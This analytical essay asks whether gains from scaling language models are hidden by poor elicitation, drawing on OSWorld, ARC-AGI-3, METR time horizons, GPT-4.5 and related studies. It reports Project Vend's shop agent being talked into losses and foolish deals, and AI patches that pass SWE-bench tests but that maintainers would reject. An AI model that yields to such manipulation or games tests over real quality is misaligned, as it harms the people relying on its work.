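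Long, real-world tasks require a scaffold that question-and-answer benchmarks do not. The scaffold must handle screenshots and clicks, retain a figure the model read 200 steps earlier, and let the model ask the user questions. The model must also have learned when to check the inbox again and when to stop and ask. It gets little practice at this from ordinary text, which seldom records what someone's screen looked like after each click.

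*OSWorld 2.0* reports a failure caused almost entirely by the loop of screenshots and clicks around the model. In a travel-booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the screen. The model finds the close button in the screenshot and picks the right spot to click, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A larger model that reasons for longer before each click could do worse.

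Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, and on long tasks these are rare until a model is very accurate. In eight attempts at a 100-step task, a model with 95% accuracy per step has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model with 99% accuracy has about a 97% chance. Anyone who built the training environments a model generation too early would have concluded that they didn't work, so developers tend to build them after the model.

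The environments also take a lot of work to build. For its 108 tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* needed 31 imitation websites with consistent accounts and message histories. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks by hand, because tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files and loopholes in the scoring. Training needs far more tasks than testing does, so there can be a long delay between a capable model and a product that uses it.

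### Computer use, 2024 to 2026

The reply to Ruthenis gave computer use as its main example of a hidden gain, and there are now two and a half years of scores to compare it with. The first version of OSWorld came out in April 2024, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The benchmark has 369 tasks on a real desktop, most of which take a person a couple of minutes. In the original experiments, people completed about 72% of them and the best model about 12%.

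In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use in an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others. Such quick transfer would be expected if the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. It still scored only 14.9% from screenshots alone, in LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, and 22.0% with more steps allowed, in LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 38.1% for a model that combined the vision of GPT-4o, by then eight months old, with reinforcement learning for operating a computer.

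XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark in July 2025 and renamed it OSWorld-Verified, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5% and GPT-5.4 at 75% in *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. By June 2026, the leading models scored between 78.7% and 85.4% in a table by R&D World (2026). In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2%. Scores had gone from very low in 2024 to near the benchmark's ceiling two years later.

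Two entries in Wizwand's list don't fit this steady climb. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 20.7%, while Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 41.8%. Both large models are far stronger than the small one at most other work. Wizwand doesn't explain the method behind these scores, but an unsuitable set-up is a more likely cause of the two low ones than the models being unable to use a mouse.

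The history fits the overhang but doesn't establish it. That would require giving an older model, such as the original GPT-4, the same computer-use training and finding that it gained much less. No such experiment has been made public.

#### Finished tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* replaced the old benchmark's two-minute tasks with ones that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, while tasks in the old benchmark took about 30. Each new task has about 27 checkpoints. The benchmark reports both full completion, which the paper calls binary accuracy and Epoch AI explains as the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed.

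| Model and setting | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% |

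GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score but behind it on finished tasks, so their ranking depends on the column. With 108 tasks, a five-point difference in the first column can easily be due to chance.

If a model passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would almost never pass all 27. It would need to pass about 94% of checkpoints to finish 20.6% of tasks. The real results lie between these extremes because the agent does nearly everything right on some tasks and goes wrong early on others, so its errors aren't independent.

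Models still did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and the models in that comparison finished none that take longer. But 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were also hard for the agents, often because something on the screen moved or because the result had to look or sound right.

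In the transcripts, agents forgot a stated condition, missed a message that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted without checking. The researchers seldom found a model that couldn't click or write code. Finding and fixing their own errors made up less than 7% of what the agents did. The paper concludes that progress depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on agents that can keep track of a task and catch their mistakes.

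That was in June 2026, and newer models soon did much better. The scores come from several versions of the test, however. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 on its leaderboard. Vellum gives Anthropic's own figures on a task release from August, and Steel.dev warns that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses a subset that runs without internet access, and reports only partial scores:

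| Source | Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Vellum | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Vellum | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 65.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |

Opus 5 alone has three different partial-credit scores here. Astra's 72.6% can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because Astra's score includes partial credit and Opus 4.8's counts only finished tasks. The rate of full completion does seem to have about doubled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a much larger change than the few points that then separated the leading models on OSWorld-Verified. The scores don't show whether pretraining, post-training or something else produced the gain.

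The agents' tools also differ. The official runs mostly limit agents to the graphical interface, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets them type commands and run scripts on the same machine. The extra tools are sensible for someone who wants the work done, but a high score with this harness would measure something other than the ability to use a graphical interface.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

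Memory is one thing a scaffold supplies on a long task, and a September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and a game can take hundreds of moves. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

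| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, only the model's visible notes carry over, so it has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, OpenAI's software compresses it. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

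OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and short notes. Once that history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history instead of cutting it raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

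ARC Prize uses the 62.7% to compare models because it was measured with the same minimal interface every company's model gets. The games supply all the information needed to solve them, and deciding what to remember is part of the test. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with that. Testing with the adapter instead measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

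OpenAI's objection has some merit. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps them in a way that has little to do with puzzles. A uniform interface may also handicap one company's models more than another's. But if every developer brings its own software, the test can't separate the model's contribution from the software's. ARC Prize has decided to publish both figures. The score from the uniform interface is more useful for comparing models, while the score with the developer's software is closer to what a customer would get.

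Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. The technology site TNW made this comparison and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the old method hid much of what Astra could do but still showed that it was a big advance. The two-by-two test is incomplete because Sol has no score on the semi-private games with the adapter. The closest substitute is its 25-point gain on the public games. Astra gained 37 points, and might have gained more if it hadn't reached the top of the scale.

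### Project Vend as a forecast

When an agent fails, people often blame missing scaffolding but rarely check later whether they were right. Anthropic's Project Vend is an exception. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, under the name Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It lost money. It sold goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that did not exist.

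In its first report, Anthropic said many of these mistakes were "very likely the result of the model needing additional scaffolding", meaning more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. It expected many of the failures could be fixed.

For the second phase, which it reported on in December 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius a system for keeping track of customers, better web search, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. The shop now mostly made a profit, with few weeks at a loss. Anthropic thought the required procedures had helped a lot but the chief executive had helped little, since it approved most requests to be generous. Staff could still talk the agents into foolish deals, including a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price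 fixed in advance, which is illegal in the United States.

The forecast got the outcome right, but its explanation is less certain because Anthropic had also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4 and then with Sonnet 4.5. Nobody ran Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. Some of the repairs closely match the earlier failures. For example, an agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss, though a better model might have asked about the cost without being shown it.

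### METR's time horizon

Counting steps only works when everyone agrees on what a step is. METR's time horizon avoids the problem because it counts human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model on every task six times. It then fits a curve of the form

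P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log H − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task. H, the 50% time horizon, is the length at which the curve crosses one half. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the model runs, which is usually a fraction of the human time.

METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon H was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random at a constant rate, it would have had a 50% chance of success on every task of length H. A model's limit at a given length therefore comes in good part from particular things it cannot do, which more attempts or more careful checking may not fix.

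Horizons have grown quickly. In METR's January 2026 table, which uses a larger set of tasks, GPT-5 has a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The last figure is only a lower bound because the benchmark doesn't have enough long tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. Of the 228 tasks in the set, 82 take a person under four minutes. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those, so they contribute almost nothing to an estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to half. That estimate depends on the few very long tasks. The benchmark therefore has a ceiling effect too, although its scale was supposed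 to have no upper limit.

Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to do each one to time it. Fewer people can finish longer tasks, and those people cost more. Work that takes several days also tends to depend on colleagues and earlier decisions, so it's hard to turn into a self-contained, automatically graded test. METR says its agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

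Poor elicitation could also cause an underestimate. METR begins each evaluation by testing scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks, and it found no significant difference when it compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. But that comparison used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and a model that can work for 16 hours may need help from its scaffold that neither of those models could have used.

### Patches that pass the tests

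A higher score on an automatic test can also mean less than it seems to. In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 repairs by AI agents as they would any contribution. The reviewers did not know which repairs came from a person and which from a model.

Nearly all of the models' repairs had passed the benchmark's tests, but METR found that the maintainers would have merged roughly half as many as the test scores suggest. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had merged years before. After the adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than on the tests. Some rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's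 conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the fault.

The tests overstated how much more useful Claude Opus 4 was than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they missed most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the number of repairs that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more. Most of the gain came from repairs that worked but were still too poorly written to accept. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only to 63, and the main improvement was in the quality of the code.

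METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. It regards this as weak evidence, and when only the best model of each period is included, the difference falls to about 4 points a year and is not statistically significant. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the code after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks that better prompts and elicitation could fix many of the rejected repairs. Such elicitation would have to address the maintainers' objections. A developer who adjusts a scaffold until more tests pass may well raise the benchmark score without resolving those objections.

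## Hidden gains or a real slowdown

A flat score after a larger training run has at least four possible explanations, and the score alone cannot separate them.

The gain may be hidden because scores are already near the test's maximum or because the elicitation method doesn't bring out the new ability. If the method is the problem, a newer one should produce a gap between the larger and smaller models' scores.

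Returns to pretraining may really have fallen, with each tenfold increase in computation adding less useful ability than the one before, perhaps because the best text has run out. This can happen even while the scaling law holds, because the law describes loss, not usefulness. If returns have fallen, the larger model should perform close to the smaller one whatever elicitation method people try.

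The increase in computation may have been too small to produce a noticeable improvement. In that case, the returns to scaling would be unchanged, and the larger model should be slightly better at nearly everything, by about as much as the trend from smaller models predicts.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may instead have replaced pretraining as the source of progress. In that case, scores would rise again once developers adopted these methods, but they would rise just as much with the smaller model, so the rise wouldn't be evidence of hidden gains from scaling.

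| Explanation | Larger against smaller model, old method | Larger against smaller model, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gain | About level | Larger model clearly ahead |
| Falling returns | About level | About level |
| Increase too small | Larger model slightly ahead | Larger model slightly ahead |
| Replacement | About level | Both much better, but about level |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Developers might have turned to reinforcement learning because returns to pretraining had fallen, and the explanation may differ between types of task.

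### GPT-4.5

The best public test case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. Most observers took it to be the model that press reports in late 2024 had called Orion.

GPT-4.5's exact training compute is uncertain. In the system card (a safety report released with the model), OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest language model and said it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times, which could mean several things. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had a few days' early access, wrote that it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, in notes that Willison quotes in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, so Karpathy's figure would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10^26.

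If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold increase in compute should bring about half as much improvement as the 67- to 100-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By 2025, however, people were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, and one outside guess is that GPT-4o used 8 × 10^25 FLOPs. If that is right, GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) gives scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The last column is calculated from them, and shows how many times higher the odds of success were for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o:

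| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 2.2× |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 5.7× |
| MMMLU (multilingual) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 1.3× |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | not given | 1.3× |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 1.6× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 1.4× |

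GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every one of these tests, with a median rise in the odds of about 1.5-fold. The trend that Ho and colleagues found in Meta's Llama models predicts a 1.5-fold rise for ten times the compute and a 1.2-fold rise for three times, on a benchmark with a slope of 1. This check is rough, because the slopes of these benchmarks differ and GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, but it gives no sign that returns had collapsed. The gain was much larger on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, where OpenAI reports 78% for GPT-4.5, 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1.

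GPT-4.5 was disappointing mostly in comparison with reasoning models. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, o3-mini was 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5 but beat it by 51 points on AIME and 23 on SWE-bench Verified. o3-mini lost on SWE-Lancer and the multilingual test, so reasoning training had overtaken scale in mathematics and some programming but not everywhere. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

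Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 was well ahead of GPT-4o on general knowledge, but that many early users found it weaker than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 at mathematics, coding and logic. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) concluded that scaling pretraining alone now faced enormous costs, a shortage of good data and diminishing returns.

Karpathy found GPT-4.5 slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. Two years earlier, he had been at a hackathon where people struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. People now remember that improvement as enormous, so a first impression that a model is only slightly better is weak evidence about what it can do. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* points out that OpenAI also released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which made the improvement between those two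 look smaller.

It is harder to say whether the model could have done better with other elicitation. METR had seven days with an earlier version and ran it in a scaffold optimized for o1. Its time horizon in that scaffold was about 30 minutes, between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI tried custom scaffolds and prompts in its own tests but still described the results as lower bounds on what the model could do.

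#### On or below the trend

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* also tests whether GPT-4.5 fell short. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so their training methods should have differed little. The essay fits a curve to these models' benchmark scores against pretraining compute, extends it to GPT-4.5, and finds that GPT-4.5 scores on or above the curve.

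Starting the calculation from GPT-4 gives a similar answer, but only if better methods made each unit of compute four times as effective every year. Over two years that is a factor of 16, which would give GPT-4.5 about 160 times GPT-4's effective compute. With logarithmic returns, more than half of the expected improvement would then come from better methods rather than the larger run. A commenter on the essay added that post-training had become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, and that outsiders can't correct for this without the base models.

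The companies' own statements favour continued scaling, though they had models to sell. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that every new order of magnitude of compute brings "novel capabilities" and that pretraining and reasoning "will complement each other". Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Anthropic told the newsletter that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that models were scaled up because smaller ones weren't smart enough to benefit from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in effect a claim that scale and such training are complements. None of these statements includes a comparison of a large and a small model after the same reasoning training, which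 would test that claim. Interconnects itself expected scaling to continue but thought pretraining alone would no longer bring breakthroughs on the level of o1 or R1.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI then did something it had not done before and released a flagship model with less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times more than the last, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

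Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers an explanation for the decrease other than falling returns. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made extra post-training very effective, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer could use them to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

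That explains why a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same training. A commenter in a forum debate about scaling argued that if GPT-4.5 had the best post-training available, ten times the compute added little. Otherwise, the commenter asked, why would OpenAI hold back on the most expensive model it had ever built?

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which cost more on a larger model because the model has to run through the training tasks. It also requires good training data, which takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude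 3.6 Sonnet, and saw that as a disaster.

The account is plausible, and it means that OpenAI did not run the most informative experiment. The two-by-two test would compare GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each with ordinary post-training and with o1-style reasoning training. Three of the four results exist, since OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, but there is no result for GPT-4.5 with reasoning training. If that model had beaten o1 by more than GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, that would have been good evidence that the old method hid a gain. If it had only matched o1, replacement would have been the better explanation. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, noted the company's hint that GPT-4.5 might become the basis of a reasoning model. But within a month and a half, OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

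Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months, but at that rate it would take up most of the training budget in not much more than a year. After that, further growth would require larger training runs overall. Even if GPT-6 did use more compute, that would not show that returns to pretraining had held up, because its developer might have spent the extra compute on reinforcement learning.

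The evidence so far on GPT-4.5 is better explained by a small increase in compute and a shift to reasoning training than by a collapse in returns to scaling. GPT-4.5 is weak evidence of a hidden gain, because much of its improvement was visible and nobody published a test of the rest.

### The best score at a given pretraining compute

One model can't show whether later methods bring out more from the same pretraining, but thousands of models can. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 further models themselves. For each of six benchmarks they estimated how the best score that post-training can reach depends on the base model's pretraining compute:

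q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and β sets how fast the limit rises with compute. The limit q is the score that 98% of models with that much compute stay below, rather than the highest observed score, because odd results are common. To find q, the fit counts a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it.

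The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. If better post-training had brought out hidden capabilities, clearly more than 2% of the newer models should have scored above the limit fitted on the earlier period for their compute.

On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories), the share of newer models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The limits on these benchmarks rise with compute, so larger pretraining runs still helped, but the next generation of post-training did not shift them. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the limit moved somewhat in the earliest comparison. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, it kept moving up.

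The rise in the limit on MATH is the closest thing in the study to an overhang. Among models released later, up to March 2026, the limit rose mainly for those with a lot of pretraining compute and hardly at all for those with little. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the coefficient for the effect of size on the odds of a right answer also rose, from 0.25 at the start of the data to 0.76 at the end. Size mattered more as methods improved, as one would expect if the two are complements.

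The same analysis estimates the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Start of the data | End of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The limit of what a 13-billion-parameter model could do in mathematics was far above 3%. The rise on MMLU-Pro may be consistent with the stable limit on that benchmark, because a model of a given size can now be trained with far more pretraining compute than before.

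Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the post-trained limit. On MMLU-Pro the base models were already close to it, while on MATH and IFEval they were well below. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the post-trained limit rose steadily with compute. An evaluator who compared only base models could therefore have missed a benefit from scale.

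The study has three limitations as a test for hidden gains. The models differ in much besides compute, and newer ones may have learned more mathematics in post-training, which would mean that post-training created the ability rather than elicited it. Leaked test questions could also inflate mathematics scores. The researchers tested for this by checking, across 90 models, whether those released after the 2025 AIME did better on it than their scores on an older test predicted. They found no clear sign of inflation (p = 0.15) but could not rule out a modest effect. Finally, every model went through the same evaluation pipeline, so an ability that needs its own tools or scaffold would not have appeared.

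### Ord's case that the gains come from longer answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that most of the benefit of reasoning models comes from the extra computation they spend on each answer. He tried to separate two effects of reinforcement learning, which improves a model at a given answer length and also teaches it to use longer chains of thought well.

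He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each benchmark, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it produced. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of tokens raised the score by about the same amount. He used this line to estimate what the reasoning model would have scored with only as many tokens as the base model used. The gap between that score and the base model's is the gain from training when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

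| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest chains on MATH had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers. A developer pays for training once, but those extra tokens cost money every time the model is used. If Ord is right, much of the progress since late 2024 raised the cost per answer more than scaling up pretraining would have.

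Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to divide the gain about equally between training and longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking. But even then the model wrote chains of thought about twice as long as the base model's, so their figure for training included some benefit from length, which Ord's method corrects for.

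A more basic problem is that a gain may need both the training and the extra tokens. If the base model would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens because it couldn't make use of them, then the 28 points on MATH depend on the training as much as on the tokens, and assigning them all to longer answers is arbitrary. Ord accepts that the training makes long chains productive, so his percentages are best read as describing running costs, not causes.

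Critics also objected that the analysis covers only one pair of models from one company, and that public comparisons don't separate the effects of changes in the base model, the post-training and the test settings. They added that the extra computation at answer time may not always be needed, because a developer can have the model reason at length, keep the answers that pass verification, and train the next model to reach them more directly.

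Ord assumed that both models had the same pretraining, which is the main limitation of his result for the question of hidden gains. The result shows what reasoning training and longer answers add to one base model, but not whether they would have added more to a larger one. We would need to know that to distinguish a hidden gain from replacement.

Ord did take a position on pretraining when a reader objected that it hadn't stalled. The reader thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was too small to impress anyone, because it was closer to a tenfold increase in computing power than a hundredfold one. The reader expected enough computing power for a hundredfold step only between 2028 and 2030, and thought the rapid growth of reinforcement learning was a one-time boost, after which pretraining would matter more again.

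Ord replied by separating three claims. He thought the scaling laws for loss might well still hold. But he said that yearly growth in compute for leading models had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now had less practical value, possibly because developers had already used the best text. As evidence for the drop in practical value, he cited OpenAI's quick withdrawal of GPT-4.5 and an xAI model that used even more compute but ranked only about fifth.

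The withdrawal is ambiguous, because a company may drop a more capable model because it is too expensive to run. Ord regarded that cost as part of the reason pretraining had stalled, which is reasonable if the question is what scaling is worth to a company. The cost is weaker evidence about whether the larger model could do more.

### The dispute over a general overhang

A related argument on LessWrong in 2025 was about whether current models have much more ability than anyone has brought out. It began when someone who had studied open models at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued in a post that companies race to build the next model before they understand the present one, and so leave behind untapped abilities that safety rules don't take into account. The writer noted that people discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and expected the same to be true of newer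 models. If a rule requires a developer to stop when a model shows a dangerous ability, the model may have had that ability for some time before a test reveals it.

One commenter guessed that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the capabilities that are easy to elicit. Messy real-world tasks might be an exception. To allow for this, evaluators could conservatively assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as it does on the tasks developers train it for. The same commenter thought that spending far more computation on each answer might show what models will be able to do six to twelve months later, though at a much higher price.

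Others asked for an example of something useful that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. One of them had seen models fail on unfamiliar code and difficult bugs, and thought the models lacked intelligence, not scaffolding. The post's author listed methods such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds, but didn't name a task. Another commenter suggested several tasks, including running a simulated vending business and using a computer through a graphical interface. Models made mistakes on these tasks that they made much less often in Claude Code, where developers had put in far more work. A third commenter pointed out that models are generally worse at computer use than at coding, so the extra mistakes don't prove poor elicitation.

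The most specific objection came from a participant who said METR had put a lot of effort into improving scaffolds for its own tasks and had outperformed many commercial scaffolds of the time. Even so, by this account, METR gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the companies' next round of post-training. The participant took this as evidence that even the best scaffold from three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically. The participant also gave figures for Claude Opus 4, which scored 67% on SWE-bench with a minimal scaffold and 74% with a better one.

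This is a good argument against a large overhang in scaffolds, and it agrees with METR's later finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own simple scaffolds. But post-training is also a form of elicitation. If the companies' next release used the same pretrained model with better post-training, then waiting six months revealed the kind of reserve that the original post described. The participant partly accepted this, and said the arrival of reasoning models had been evidence of an overhang in post-training. It was unclear how much of that overhang remained.

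This general kind of overhang also differs from a hidden gain from scale. If a two-year-old model could match today's models after better training, the post's author would be right about untapped abilities. But the extra pretraining in today's models would have contributed nothing visible, which would be evidence against the idea that scaling had produced gains for new methods to reveal.

### Can the claim be refuted?

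Critics can fairly object that "the gain is hidden" can explain any failure to improve. When a larger model doesn't score higher, a defender can blame the prompt, the scaffold or the training, and if improving those doesn't help, the defender can blame whatever nobody has tried yet. The LessWrong exchange over examples had this problem. When asked what current models could do with better elicitation, the author replied that people would know much more in three years and that failing to think of an example now proved little. That may be true, but it doesn't support the claim that there is an overhang, because it would be equally true without one.

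A flat score does not refute the claim, then, but the claim makes a prediction about what happens when methods change. Two results would count against it:

- A new method raises the old and new models equally, so that models which tied before still tie.
- The old model, once it has the new method, matches the new model's best score.

In both cases the method may be a real advance, but there is still no gain from the larger pretraining run. The comparison has to measure gains in odds and use a test that the models are not close to maxing out. It also needs enough tasks, because finding no difference in an experiment as small as the CORE-Bench comparison would have ruled out very little.

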